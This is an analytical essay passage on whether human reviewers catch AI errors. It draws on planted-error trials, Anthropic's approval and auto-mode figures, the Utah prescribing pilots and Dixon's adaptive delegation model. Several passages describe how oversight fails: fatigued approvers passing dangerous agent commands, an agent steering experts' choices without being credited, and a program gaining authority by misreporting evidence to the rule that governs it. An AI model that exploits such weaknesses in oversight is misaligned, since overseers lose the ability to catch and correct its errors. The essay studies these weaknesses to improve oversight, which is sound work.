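Time is the easiest part to calculate. An official who works seven hours a day and spends four minutes on each file signs 105 letters a day. If a proper check takes twelve minutes, the official can do only 35. A manager who expects 105 has decided that most letters will go out without a proper check. When one is wrong, the manager is more responsible than the official, who couldn't change the quota.

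Responsibility also depends on information and power. An official who sees only the draft letter can answer for whether it makes sense, but not for a payslip they never saw. One who can only sign or delay can't answer for failing to grant the claim. A Polish adviser whose manager prohibited changes couldn't fairly answer for leaving a job seeker in the wrong category. An official who had the file, enough time and the power to change the result, but signed without looking, has none of these excuses.

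A serious objection to this condition is that people and organisations often answer for things they couldn't have judged. A minister answers to parliament for the mistakes of thousands of officials. A manufacturer may have to pay for an injury from a defective product even if nobody was careless. Answering in these cases means explaining what happened, correcting it and compensating the victim, none of which requires personal blame. A benefits office can owe all of that to every claimant it wrongly refuses, however little its officials knew.

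The objection succeeds, but it also weakens the case for sign-off. If the aim is for someone to explain and repair mistakes, the office can name a responsible manager and open the file when a claimant complains, without requiring a signature on every letter. If the signature is meant to show that a person has judged the claim, every letter needs one, but an official can honestly sign only as many letters as they have judged claims.

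An office could make sign-off more truthful by having the official record what they checked. After a minute's work, an official can truthfully write "I compared the income figure with the payslip" and fairly answer for that claim. The office would remain responsible for the rest of the letter, and the claimant would know which parts of her case no person had examined.

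## Do reviewers catch what machines get wrong?

An official can compare the income figure with the payslip, honestly record having done so, and still overlook a wrong digit. The main factual disagreement between supporters and critics of sign-off is how often reviewers miss such errors. One measure is the catch rate, the share of a system's harmful errors that a reviewer stops. But an official who refuses to sign anything has a catch rate of 100%, so a good study also counts the correct decisions that reviewers spoil.

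Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe three increasingly demanding ways for oversight to work. In a handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. Error detection requires the person to notice a bad output and decide whether to override it. Synergy requires the person and the system to do better together than either would alone. Officials who can process claims by hand when the program crashes may still be poor at finding its mistakes, so success at handover is not evidence that they can detect errors.

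### Experts against formulas

Psychologists compared people with simple formulas long before offices had AI. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl looked at tasks such as predicting whether a prisoner would reoffend after release. An expert can weigh the facts in a prisoner's file mentally, or a clerk can put the same facts into a formula that adds up points. Meehl reviewed about twenty studies, and in almost all of them the formula did at least as well as the expert.

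*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) combined 136 studies that compared experts' predictions about health and human behaviour with those of formulas. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They did substantially better than the experts in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the method of analysis, while the experts did substantially better in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equal. More experienced experts did no better against the formulas.

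The experts did relatively worse when they had interviewed the person. The results therefore give little reason to trust an official's impression of a claimant's honesty from a telephone call, since forming that impression is close to what the interviewers did. They count less against calling to ask whether her employer still pays her, because someone else can verify the answer.

This evidence weakens the claim that people should have the final say because their judgment is generally better. It doesn't show how often reviewers catch machine errors, since most of it compares experts and formulas working separately, whereas a reviewer sees the machine's answer.

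Meehl also described the strongest case for overruling a formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then you learn that he has just broken his leg. The formula leaves out broken legs because they are too rare to have affected the data behind it, but anyone who hears about this one can tell that he is now much less likely to go. An official who learns that a claimant lost her job last week is in much the same position.

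In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded that experts who are free to overrule a formula find too many exceptions, and so introduce more errors than they correct.

Even a low rate of false exceptions can cancel the benefit of human review. Suppose a program decides 1,000 claims and gets 950 right. Of its 50 mistakes, 20 concern people who have just lost their jobs, and the official corrects 15 of those. If the official also sees an exception in 2% of the 950 correct decisions, that adds 19 new mistakes, so the office ends up with 54 instead of 50, even though the official caught three quarters of the mistakes about job loss. At 1%, the official would add nine or ten mistakes, and the review would reduce the total by five or six.

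A broken leg is a persuasive example because it is decisive and easy to verify. Most reasons for overruling a program, such as a feeling that a claimant's story is implausible, are neither.

### People with AI before 2025

Green and Chen (2019) tested reviewers of an algorithm more directly in *Disparate Interactions*. (Ben Green later criticised policies that require human oversight.) They asked people recruited online to predict whether criminal defendants would miss their court date or be rearrested if released before trial. Some participants also saw an algorithm's risk score.

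Even when participants saw the algorithm's score, they predicted less accurately than the algorithm did alone. They also couldn't reliably judge their own accuracy or the algorithm's. The score raised their estimates more for Black defendants and lowered them more for white defendants, so human review added bias.

The argument from machine limits depends on people being able to tell when the machine is wrong, and the experiment provides evidence about whether they can. However, its participants weren't judges, and no real defendant's freedom depended on their answers. Experienced judges may do better, or they may be more confident without being more accurate.

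*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It compared people using AI with either the people or the AI alone, whichever did better. On average, the combination did worse by 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). If scores follow a bell curve, the average combined result would be at about the 41st percentile of results for the better of the two alone.

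People performed better with AI than without it, by 0.64 on the same scale. A study can therefore truthfully report that AI helped people decide, even though the AI alone would have done better.

Within that average, combining people and AI helped when people alone were more accurate than the AI, and hurt when the AI alone was more accurate. A likely reason is that people who are better at a task are also better at recognising bad suggestions. Performance also fell when the combinations had to choose among options, but they did better when the task was to create something, such as a piece of writing.

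When a benefits office buys a program because it makes fewer mistakes than the officials, and then has the officials approve every decision, it chooses the conditions in which combinations of people and AI did worst. The experiments used AI that is now outdated, but progress since 2023 probably makes the result more relevant, because better AI should outperform people at more tasks.

The meta-analysis's average result may not hold in a particular office. Officials there may know things the program doesn't, as in the broken-leg case, whereas experimenters often give the person and the program the same information. The meta-analysis is therefore the strongest evidence about reviewers who know only what is in the file the program used.

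### A wrong answer in front of a trained eye

Automation bias is easiest to measure when researchers plant errors. Dratsch and colleagues did this with 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the experiment and its limits. The radiologists rated each image on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. For each image, they also saw a rating they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten of these ratings were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

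| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

With a correct suggestion, the three groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate. With a wrong one, the inexperienced radiologists misjudged about three quarters of the cases they would otherwise have rated correctly, and the very experienced ones misjudged a little under half. Experience therefore helped much more with resisting a bad suggestion than with using a good one. An office that compared its reviewers only on ordinary files, where the program is usually right, might not see any difference between them.

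The experiment used no real AI product, so it measured how radiologists respond to advice they think comes from a machine. The planted error rate was also high, at 30% after the first ten images. A working product would presumably be wrong less often, which might make its users trust it more.

*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, another 2026 review, reports similar findings elsewhere in medicine. Clinicians reading chest X-rays followed incorrect advice even when warned that the system was unreliable. In pathology, an AI assistant improved performance overall but led readers to follow wrong suggestions on hard cases. The review extrapolates from these findings to ultrasound, its subject, and notes that nobody has run a comparable experiment on people doing live scans.

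The mammogram figures apply even less well to benefit claims. Rating a mammogram means judging a picture, and no document in the file gives the right answer. A misread payslip is easier to catch because the official can look at the payslip. The experiment strongly supports the critics' claim that a reviewer who looks at the case can still be drawn to the machine's answer. It is weaker evidence about reviewers who can compare the machine's number with the one on the payslip, and it doesn't show whether an office's officials open the file at all.

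### Physicians and a machine that slowly failed

Radiologists in that experiment faced a machine that made occasional mistakes. A machine can also break down gradually after a software update or a change in the data. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether reviewers notice this kind of failure in a randomised trial published in November, *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*.

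The researchers recruited 48 physicians, including 18 final-year medical students, and asked each to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The physicians could replay each recording as often as they liked. They had help from an AI that had supposedly been right 96% of the time in earlier testing, but the researchers had scripted its answers. The sounds came in four blocks of ten, half normal and half abnormal, and the AI became less accurate with each block. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with an image from a different recording, as a further clue that something was wrong.

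| Block | AI's accuracy | Physicians' accuracy with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 81.5% |
| 2 | 60% | Above the AI's, but below physicians' unaided accuracy |
| 3 | 50% | Above the AI's, but below physicians' unaided accuracy |
| 4 | 0% | 58.3% |

Half of the physicians classified each sound before they saw the AI's answer. Their unaided accuracy didn't fall significantly over the four blocks, so harder recordings don't explain the decline.

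In the first block, the physicians' final answers were less accurate than the AI's own. The AI was wrong about one sound in ten. To end up at 81.5% accuracy, the physicians must have rejected about 10% of its correct answers if they never caught its errors, and about 21% if they always did. Their false-alarm rate was therefore between these figures. By the error threshold in the off-switch game, any rate in that range is too high for a reviewer of a fairly reliable system.

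In the last block, the AI was wrong about every sound. There were only two possible answers, so a physician was right exactly when they overruled the AI. The physicians' catch rate was 58%, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

Schlicker and her colleagues suggest two standards for successful oversight. The person and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the person alone. The physicians missed the first standard when the AI was good, and the second in all three blocks where it was poor. Still, they corrected some of the failing AI's mistakes, so a hospital with a broken system would have been better off with their review.

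After the experiment, only six of the 48 physicians mentioned on their own that the system had become less reliable. The number rose to 18 when the researchers asked directly about changes. Some physicians must therefore have rejected one wrong answer after another without concluding that the system was failing. Someone looking at statistics for the whole hospital may be better placed to notice such a decline than a physician judging individual cases.

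#### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Schlicker and her colleagues expected physicians to do better if they formed their own view first, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend for people reviewing AI agents. Half of the physicians listened to each sound, answered and rated their confidence. Then they saw the AI's answer and could change their own. The other half saw the AI's answer first.

Judging before seeing the AI didn't improve physicians' accuracy overall. In the last block, where it should have helped most, those who judged first were 52.1% accurate, compared with 64.6% for those who saw the AI first. With 24 people in each group, the standard error of that 12.5-point gap is about 7 points, so the result is only weak evidence that judging first does harm, but it makes a large benefit unlikely for this task.

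The physicians who judged first had often given the right answer and then abandoned it. Their first answers stayed as accurate throughout the experiment, but they lost confidence in them, and did so before they lost trust in the AI. They seem to have taken disagreement as a sign that their own judgment was getting worse. The researchers offer this explanation only tentatively, and suggest that the advertised 96% may have encouraged the physicians to doubt themselves.

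If they are right, a reviewer needs both independence and some reason to prefer their own answer when it conflicts with the machine's. A physician who has listened to the same recording as the machine may not have such a reason, but the official who has just spoken to the claimant's former employer does.

Several features of the trial limit how far its results apply. The physicians worked alone at a laptop, without a patient to examine or any other clinical information. The AI's accuracy fell from 90% to 0% within 40 cases, while a real fault may be subtler or intermittent. The trial can't separate the effect of the AI's errors in the last block from the effect of the mismatched images. Nearly half of the participants had no professional experience, though neither experience nor self-rated skill changed the results. Real wards also have interruptions and time pressure, which would probably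 make reviewers perform worse.

### Rejecting a machine that is right

Reviewers can also fail by trusting the machine too little. Doctors diagnose aortic stenosis, a narrowing of one of the heart's valves, from ultrasound images. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, five cardiologists each read 200 of these scans, half of which showed severe disease. Without help, they misdiagnosed 20.6% of the severe cases.

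The AI gave a high probability of severe disease to all of those cases and to none of the patients with mild disease or less, though it also flagged some moderate cases. A cardiologist who took every warning seriously would not have missed any severe cases. Yet the cardiologists' misdiagnosis rate improved only slightly when they could see the AI's results, and the study's main measure of accuracy didn't improve significantly. Most of their errors involved a form of the disease in which one of the usual measurements looks less alarming, and those errors persisted even though the AI indicated the correct diagnosis.

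The cardiologists did benefit in other ways. They read the scans faster, agreed with each other more, and made better decisions about whom to refer for further tests.

Five people are too few to tell us much about cardiologists in general, but the study suggests that blind deference is not the only danger. The radiologists gave up correct answers for a machine's wrong ones, whereas the cardiologists kept their own wrong answers when the machine was right. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical would help with the first problem but make the second worse. The argument from machine limits depends on reviewers who can tell when the machine is right and when it is wrong, and neither group was good at this.

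### Programmers approving an agent's commands

The largest recent set of figures comes from software. Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for writing and running programs, has a manual mode that asks users to approve commands before it runs them, so they sign off dozens of times a day. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026).

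On its own, that figure doesn't show carelessness. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of them.

Anthropic also tested reviewers with a planted error. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks, and partway through each session a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval request. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it. Testers rejected the command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Anthropic gave the same commands to "auto mode", an automated check that blocks risky actions without asking the user, and it stopped 937 of them, or 89%.

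The company also reported how often only one of the two caught the command, so readers can work out all four combinations.

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Adding a person to the automated check would have stopped six more commands, raising the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers rejected about 15% of the commands that the check blocked, but only 5% of those it missed. Six is a small number to draw conclusions from. Still, the argument from machine limits depends on people being good at catching what machines miss, and in this experiment they were worse at catching those commands than the ones the check blocked.

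Fatigue also made testers less likely to reject dangerous commands. They rejected about 17% of those that appeared early in a session, and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests. The automated check performed equally well throughout.

Anthropic published these figures to justify making auto mode the default for most of its subscribers, and it wants customers to leave its agents running for hours without interruption. It also designed the test and chose what to compare. This doesn't make the numbers wrong, but a competitor or a regulator might have designed a test that was harder for the automated check or fairer to the human reviewers.

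The testers had little to lose, because they weren't working on their own projects. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. A programmer whose own database is at risk might read more carefully. Anthropic's data from real use show the same pattern as its experiment, but they are weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users mostly chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work, and an AI model graded the harm.

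The automated check isn't a complete safeguard either. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, points out that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic itself recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

The experiment strongly supports the critics where approvals are frequent, brief and a distraction from the reviewer's main work. A benefits official is in a somewhat different position, because reading the letters is the job. But an official who has just approved fifty correct refusals has learned in much the same way to expect the next one to be correct.

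### When there is no right answer to catch

Some decisions have more than one defensible answer, so nobody can count the machine's errors. People often assume that experts keep these decisions for themselves when they hand over the routine work. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* with 50 analysts who specialise in working out cause and effect from data. The analysts used Claude Code for a realistic statistical analysis, according to *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), Anthropic's own summary of the study.

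Each analyst had to make four choices about method and then recommend whether to continue a policy. Each choice had two reasonable options, and a coin flip decided which one the agent would favour. The agent then made the best honest case for that option. The analysts didn't know that the agent had been assigned a preference.

On the four choices of method, analysts went with the agent's option 86% of the time. Without any influence from the agent, the figure would have been about 50%, because a coin flip chose the agent's option, which was as likely as not to match an analyst's own preference. The agent's preference also made analysts 53 percentage points more likely to switch away from a side they had already taken. The effect on the final recommendation wasn't statistically significant. In an analysis the researchers call exploratory, the coin flips alone predicted 82% of the recommendations,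 compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one.

The analysts' own accounts gave little sign of this. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

Both options were defensible, so an analyst who accepted a sound argument for either one made no mistake. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or just went along, so the study doesn't show how often reviewers catch errors. It does bear on real authority, because the analysts had the formal right to choose but the coin toss determined most of their choices.

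A program's recommendation can shape an official's values as well as their view of the facts, which is a problem for anyone who defends sign-off by saying that people should supply the values while machines supply the facts. Suppose a program recommends treating an unclear tenancy as a reason to refuse, and argues well for it. The official may adopt both the conclusion and the argument, and later sincerely explain the refusal as a personal judgement. A manager who read that explanation would think the official thoughtful, and couldn't tell from it that a differently configured program would have produced the opposite policy and an equally thoughtful defence of it.

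The result may not carry over to an official who handles the same type of claim every day and has settled views about it. The analysts faced one unfamiliar problem, and an agent did most of the work. Anthropic makes the agent, but these findings do little to promote it, unlike the company's figures for auto mode.

### Where reviewers do better

According to Anthropic, programmers using Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it shows them, compared with 3% of its individual requests for approval. They can evidently push back when judging whether the agent is about to do what they want. The 39% doesn't measure how often they catch harmful plans, since they may only have changed their minds or wanted a different design. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that people simply approve whatever an AI proposes.

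The difference fits the argument from incomplete instructions better than the argument from machine limits. Users know what they want the program to do, so they can spot any misunderstanding by reading a few lines of a plan. But that knowledge doesn't help them judge whether an obscure command will delete the wrong files.

People also still seem to have an advantage in some kinds of open-ended judgement. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) compared people and AI models at choosing the better of two AI safety research proposals. They used 92 pairs and scored each choice by whether it agreed with the preferences of experienced researchers. They estimated that human researchers would agree with those preferences 77% of the time. Anthropic's model Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

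The test favours people because it judges answers by what other people in the same field prefer. If the whole field shares a blind spot, a model that avoids it loses points. The researchers had also discussed their disagreements before settling their scores, and the test kept only judgements they felt strongly about. Even so, the considered view of experienced people is the best standard available for some decisions, such as whether an unusual household is the kind the legislature meant to help. For those decisions, the result supports the off-switch game's premise that the person has information the machine lacks.

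Experts may not use what they know when they review a machine's work. The researchers in *TASTE* judged proposals without an agent arguing for one side. The analysts who followed the coin flips were also experts facing a question of judgement, but an agent gave them a good case for one answer.

Reviewers have also succeeded outside the laboratory. In an incident that the UK AI Security Institute described in 2026, a human reviewer stopped a harmful change. This case shows that a reviewer can catch something important, but we can't infer from it how many similar changes other reviewers let through.

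Electrocardiogram machines, an older technology that traces the heart's electrical activity, provide better field evidence. They have long printed a suggested diagnosis with each tracing. *Black Box Warning*, an article about using language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of tracings on which the machine had wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of the cases. This is evidence of automation bias, as the article says, but it also means that clinicians rejected the machine's mistake about three times in four, a far higher rate than the radiologists or the programmers achieved.

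The clinicians had some advantages that probably explain part of the difference. They could look at the tracing itself, feel the patient's pulse and ask about the patient's history, much as an official might have the payslip on the desk and the claimant on the phone. The clinicians were also treating real people, not taking part in an experiment. The figure comes from one kind of error on one kind of test, so an office couldn't assume that its own officials would do as well.

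Catching three in four mistakes was not enough to keep patients safe. In 10% of the cases, the mistakes that reviewers missed led to unnecessary drugs to control heart rhythm or prevent blood clots.

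## Which decisions should need a signature

Reviewers who catch few errors when they check every decision might catch more if they had fewer decisions to check and more time for each. Simon's point about scarce attention suggests treating the minutes in a reviewer's day as a fixed supply. Requiring a signature on every decision spreads those minutes evenly across routine files and files that could end in an eviction. An office could instead give more of them to the files with serious consequences.

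### Dividing a fixed budget of time

Suppose a program makes 1,000 decisions a day, 10 of them harmful, and the office has one reviewer with 400 minutes a day to check them. If the reviewer checks every decision, each gets 24 seconds. If the reviewer catches 15% of the harmful decisions at that speed, that is an average of 1.5 a day.

Now suppose the reviewer checks only the 100 riskiest decisions, for four minutes each. If those 100 contain 8 of the 10 errors and the catch rate rises to 70%, the reviewer stops 5.6 errors a day, although nobody looks at the other 900 decisions.

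The ranking only has to be a little more than twice as good as chance. Checking everything catches 1.5 of the day's errors, and a reviewer with a 70% catch rate matches that if the chosen files contain 1.5/0.7, or about 2.1, errors. Checking only the riskiest 100 files therefore catches more errors as long as those files contain more than about 21% of the day's total. A random 100 would contain 10% on average.

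An office can also be too selective. The table adds two more invented cases.

| Decisions reviewed | Time for each | Harmful errors among them | Catch rate | Errors stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 24 seconds | 10 | 15% | 1.5 |
| Riskiest 200 | 2 minutes | 9 | 50% | 4.5 |
| Riskiest 100 | 4 minutes | 8 | 70% | 5.6 |
| Riskiest 50 | 8 minutes | 6 | 80% | 4.8 |

Selecting which files to review also limits the damage a reviewer can do. If 1% of files reviewed lead to false exceptions, a reviewer who checks 100 files a day instead of 1,000 spoils about one correct decision instead of ten. Selection also makes careful reading more rewarding. At £2 of effort per file, as in the earlier example, the bonus needed to encourage it falls from £200 a file to £25.

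The catch rates are the least certain part of the example. More time may not help a reviewer who trusts the machine over their own judgment, as many of the radiologists seem to have done. If four minutes of review raised the catch rate from 15% to anything below about 19%, the reviewer would do better to glance at everything.

People who review machine output seem to dislike checking all of it. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, which is less than 15 seconds each. Participants often went through every test, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking where the AI was weak or making sure borderline cases got a fair grade. They also liked checking tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade,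 which is a reason not to let reviewers choose which files they check. The workshops were about how people approached and experienced the work, so they don't show that selective checking catches more errors.

### Choosing by stakes and uncertainty

An office can turn selection into a rule by setting a threshold. The program decides alone below it, and anything above it waits for a signature. The threshold should take account of four things: the chance that the draft is wrong (p), the harm if it is (h), the chance that the reviewer would notice (c) and the minutes the review takes (t). The harm that a review prevents per minute is then

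p × h × c / t.

Suppose three files are waiting, again with invented figures.

| File | Chance of error | Harm if wrong | Catch rate | Minutes | Harm prevented per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small backdated payment | 5% | 1 | 60% | 4 | 0.0075 |
| Refusal that could lead to eviction | 1% | 50 | 60% | 4 | 0.075 |
| Suspected fraud, thin evidence | 20% | 10 | 5% | 4 | 0.025 |

The possible eviction should need a signature, even though the program is probably right about it. A threshold based only on uncertainty would send the suspected fraud to the reviewer first, but the reviewer can hardly tell whether that draft is right. A signature on it would do little good, and the office should spend the time getting better evidence.

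The office works down the list until the 400 minutes run out, and the last file it reaches sets the threshold. A fuller calculation would subtract the correct decisions that reviewers change to wrong ones and the harm that delay causes claimants. The office might also assign files to different people. Gaube and colleagues suggest that an operator could monitor individual outputs while an expert reviews the borderline ones.

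### Letting authority grow with a record

A new program has no record from which to estimate p. One cautious approach is to have people sign off on every decision at first, then require fewer signatures as the program proves reliable. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, develops a mathematical version of this approach in which the program's authority can shrink as well as grow.

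Dixon treats authority as a weight, α, between 0 and 1. What the organisation does is a blend:

α × (AI's recommendation) + (1 − α) × (reference recommendation).

The reference comes from a process the organisation has validated independently. At α = 0 the organisation ignores the AI's recommendation, and at α = 1 it follows the recommendation completely.

The right weight depends on conditions that nobody can observe directly, so the organisation estimates their probabilities and updates them. Suppose the local job market is either stable, so that last year's tax records are a good guide to income, or disrupted, so that they aren't. Yesterday the office thought there was a 10% chance of disruption. From one day to the next, a stable market has a 5% chance of becoming disrupted and a disrupted one has an 80% chance of staying disrupted. Before any new evidence, today's chance of disruption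 is therefore 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 12.5%.

The AI then reads the day's claims and reports evidence that favours disruption by 80% to 20%. Let Π(i) be the probability of state i before this evidence and q(i) the evidence for it. Bayes' rule gives the new probability as

b(i) = q(i)Π(i) / Σ<sub>j</sub> q(j)Π(j).

For disruption, this is (0.8 × 0.125) / (0.8 × 0.125 + 0.2 × 0.875), or about 36%.

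Dixon next calculates Belief-at-Risk, which is H(1 + D)C. H is the organisation's uncertainty about the state, on a scale from 0 to 1. D is how much its beliefs have just changed, and C is the average harm it expects. If a day's harm is 1 in a stable market and 10 in a disrupted one, Belief-at-Risk is now 0.946 × 1.249 × 4.27, or about 5.0. Yesterday it was about 0.9, assuming beliefs weren't changing then.

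The decision rule picks the level of authority with the highest value, counting both today's payoff and the expected value of the position it leaves for tomorrow:

V(s) = max<sub>g</sub> {r(s, g) + γE[V(s′)]}.

Here s is the organisation's current information, g is the level of authority, and γ is the weight on the future. The payoff, r, is the expected benefit of the blended action minus penalties for operational risk, Belief-at-Risk (weighted by α), departing from the reference, and intervening.

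Consider a simplified case that ignores the future, operational risk and the cost of intervening, where full authority would bring a benefit of 6 and the penalty for departing from the reference is 3α². The office then maximises 6α − α × (Belief-at-Risk) − 3α², so the best α is (6 − Belief-at-Risk)/6. It falls from 85% yesterday to about 16% today.

Dixon proves that, under stated assumptions, authority never rises when Belief-at-Risk rises, and never falls when better evidence makes delegation more valuable. Changing only the AI's stated confidence has no effect on authority. This last result follows almost immediately from leaving stated confidence out of the payoff. It offers limited protection because the evidence q also comes from the AI, so a program that can't gain authority by declaring itself 99% sure could still gain some by misreading the job market.

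Belief-at-Risk can also be low when disruption is almost certain. If the office were 99% sure of disruption and its beliefs had settled, H would be so small that Belief-at-Risk would be about 0.8, lower than on the calm day. Other parts of the payoff would then have to hold the program back. Dixon says other risk measures could replace Belief-at-Risk.

In simulated financial markets, the method protected investors from a failing AI but reduced their gains from a good one. Investors who followed an AI that broke down partway lost 2.5% a year, while the governed version gained 5.6%, slightly more than the 5.3% from the reference alone. With an excellent AI, full delegation earned 8.9% and the governed version 6.1%. Dixon's method scored better than five simpler policies in three of four settings on an objective that penalises risky delegation, but on risk-adjusted returns its average rank only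 matched that of a simple confidence threshold.

A benefits office can't refuse 16% of a claim the way an investor can buy 16% of a position. It could instead treat α as the share of decisions that the program issues alone. But then the number of files needing a human decision would rise from 150 yesterday to 840 today, leaving one reviewer less than 30 seconds for each. An office that plans to withdraw the program's authority quickly needs spare staff, or must let claims wait.

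### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah is testing a simpler form of tapering with patients. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a state-authorised pilot in which an AI issues first prescriptions for acne to adults who haven't visited a doctor. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles, according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026).

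The pilot uses sign-off in the strict sense only for the first 100 patients, when a physician approves each prescription before the patient receives it. For the next 400, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them afterwards. After that, a physician checks only a sample.

Accounts of the review process differ. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes one approving physician, then daily reviews, then a weekly sample. ABC News, drawing on the company's post, reports two physicians approving independently, then reviews at least weekly, then a monthly sample of 10% plus every case with a side effect or an escalation.

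To move to the next stage, the company needs the required number of patients, 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. These are sensible conditions, but 100 patients is a small sample. Suppose each patient gets one prescription. A system with a true agreement rate of 90% would have about a 6% chance of reaching 95 out of 100 by luck. A system with a true rate of 96%, close to what Nolla reports from earlier cases, would miss the target about a fifth of the time.

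Agreement may also be a poor measure of quality. A physician who approves everything without looking agrees with the AI 100% of the time, so careless review would lead the state to loosen review sooner. The state could guard against this by having some physicians choose a treatment before they see the AI's choice. Judging first did little for accuracy in the heart-sound trial, but here it would provide an independent answer to compare with the AI's.

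It would also help to know how often physicians agree with each other. In early data from the State of Utah on an older pilot, reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other. In that pilot, which began in January 2026, a system from Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and then a random 10% or so of the rest. Counting each class separately is a good idea because a system that handles one kind of drug well may handle another badly.

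The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected to the Doctronic pilot in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) complains that tapering makes human review "episodic rather than continuous". It argues that renewals aren't safely low-risk, because someone may need to notice that the patient's condition has changed or a laboratory test is overdue. This is a serious objection to treating all renewals alike, though a physician who signs hundreds of them quickly might miss these things too.

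The acne pilot can't yet show whether tapering works. Its first two stages last at least four and eight weeks, so sampling can't begin before late December 2026. Nolla chose acne partly because the risk is low, so even a good result wouldn't show that the same timetable suits decisions that can lead to people losing their homes.

### When the program chooses what the reviewer sees

Selective review has a weakness if the risk score comes from the program under review. If the program misreads a payslip without flagging any uncertainty, the file will get a low score and no official will open it. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues note in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026) that language models frequently misstate their confidence. If the score were no better than chance, the reviewer in the budget example would stop 0.7 errors a day, fewer than if they glanced at every file.

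The office can base the ranking partly on facts that don't depend on the program's confidence, such as a recent job change, a scanned document or the size of the possible loss. It can also have the reviewer check some files at random, so that every file has some chance of being checked.

Suppose the reviewer spends 40 of the 400 minutes on ten random files from the 900 that nobody would otherwise read, which comes to 2,500 files over 250 working days. If the score works as expected, those files will contain five or six harmful errors, and the reviewer will catch about four. If the score has become useless, they will contain about 25, and the reviewer will catch 17 or 18. The sample stops few errors itself, but it can reveal that the score has failed. Reading it reduces the number of errors the office catches by at most about half an error a day.

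A second official can audit signed letters in the same way, by rereading a random selection to estimate how many errors the first reviewer approved. Gaube and colleagues distinguish collecting this kind of evidence over days or weeks, to redesign or retrain a system, from correcting single outputs as they appear. Pooled results exposed the problem with the health-care program that used cost to measure medical need.

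Random checks are slow to find errors, however. If a software update makes the program wrong in one case in 100, a reviewer who reads ten random files a day and catches 70% of the errors in them has about a 70% chance of finding none in the first working week. An auditor may also miss an error in the tax records themselves, as the first official did.

### Errors too rare to leave a record

A good record is also weak evidence about rare disasters. If 500 patients in a row come to no serious harm, the true rate of harm could still be about 0.6%, since a rate that high would produce 500 clean cases one time in 20. A harm that affects one patient in 10,000 has a 95% chance of not appearing among the first 500. The state would need about 30,000 clean cases to conclude with the same confidence that the rate was below one in 10,000.

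Any method that widens an automated system's authority after good results tends to keep widening it until the first disaster. Dixon's formula includes the harm expected in each state, but somebody still has to think of the bad state and estimate its harm.

Hard limits apply no matter how well a program has performed. Nolla's AI can choose only among preapproved treatments that patients apply to the skin, and the pilot excludes severe acne. The Doctronic pilot excludes controlled substances, pain medication, stimulants for attention disorders and injectable drugs, according to Sheppard Mullin's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery*. Utah later excluded another drug. A benefits office could similarly require a signature on any refusal that might lead to someone losing their home, even if the case has a low risk score and the program has a long record of good decisions.

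Removing an option from the program is a stronger limit than referring cases to a person. An AI with no power to prescribe opioids can't do so even if every physician in the pilot stops paying attention, but a rule that sends possible evictions to an official still depends on the official to catch errors.

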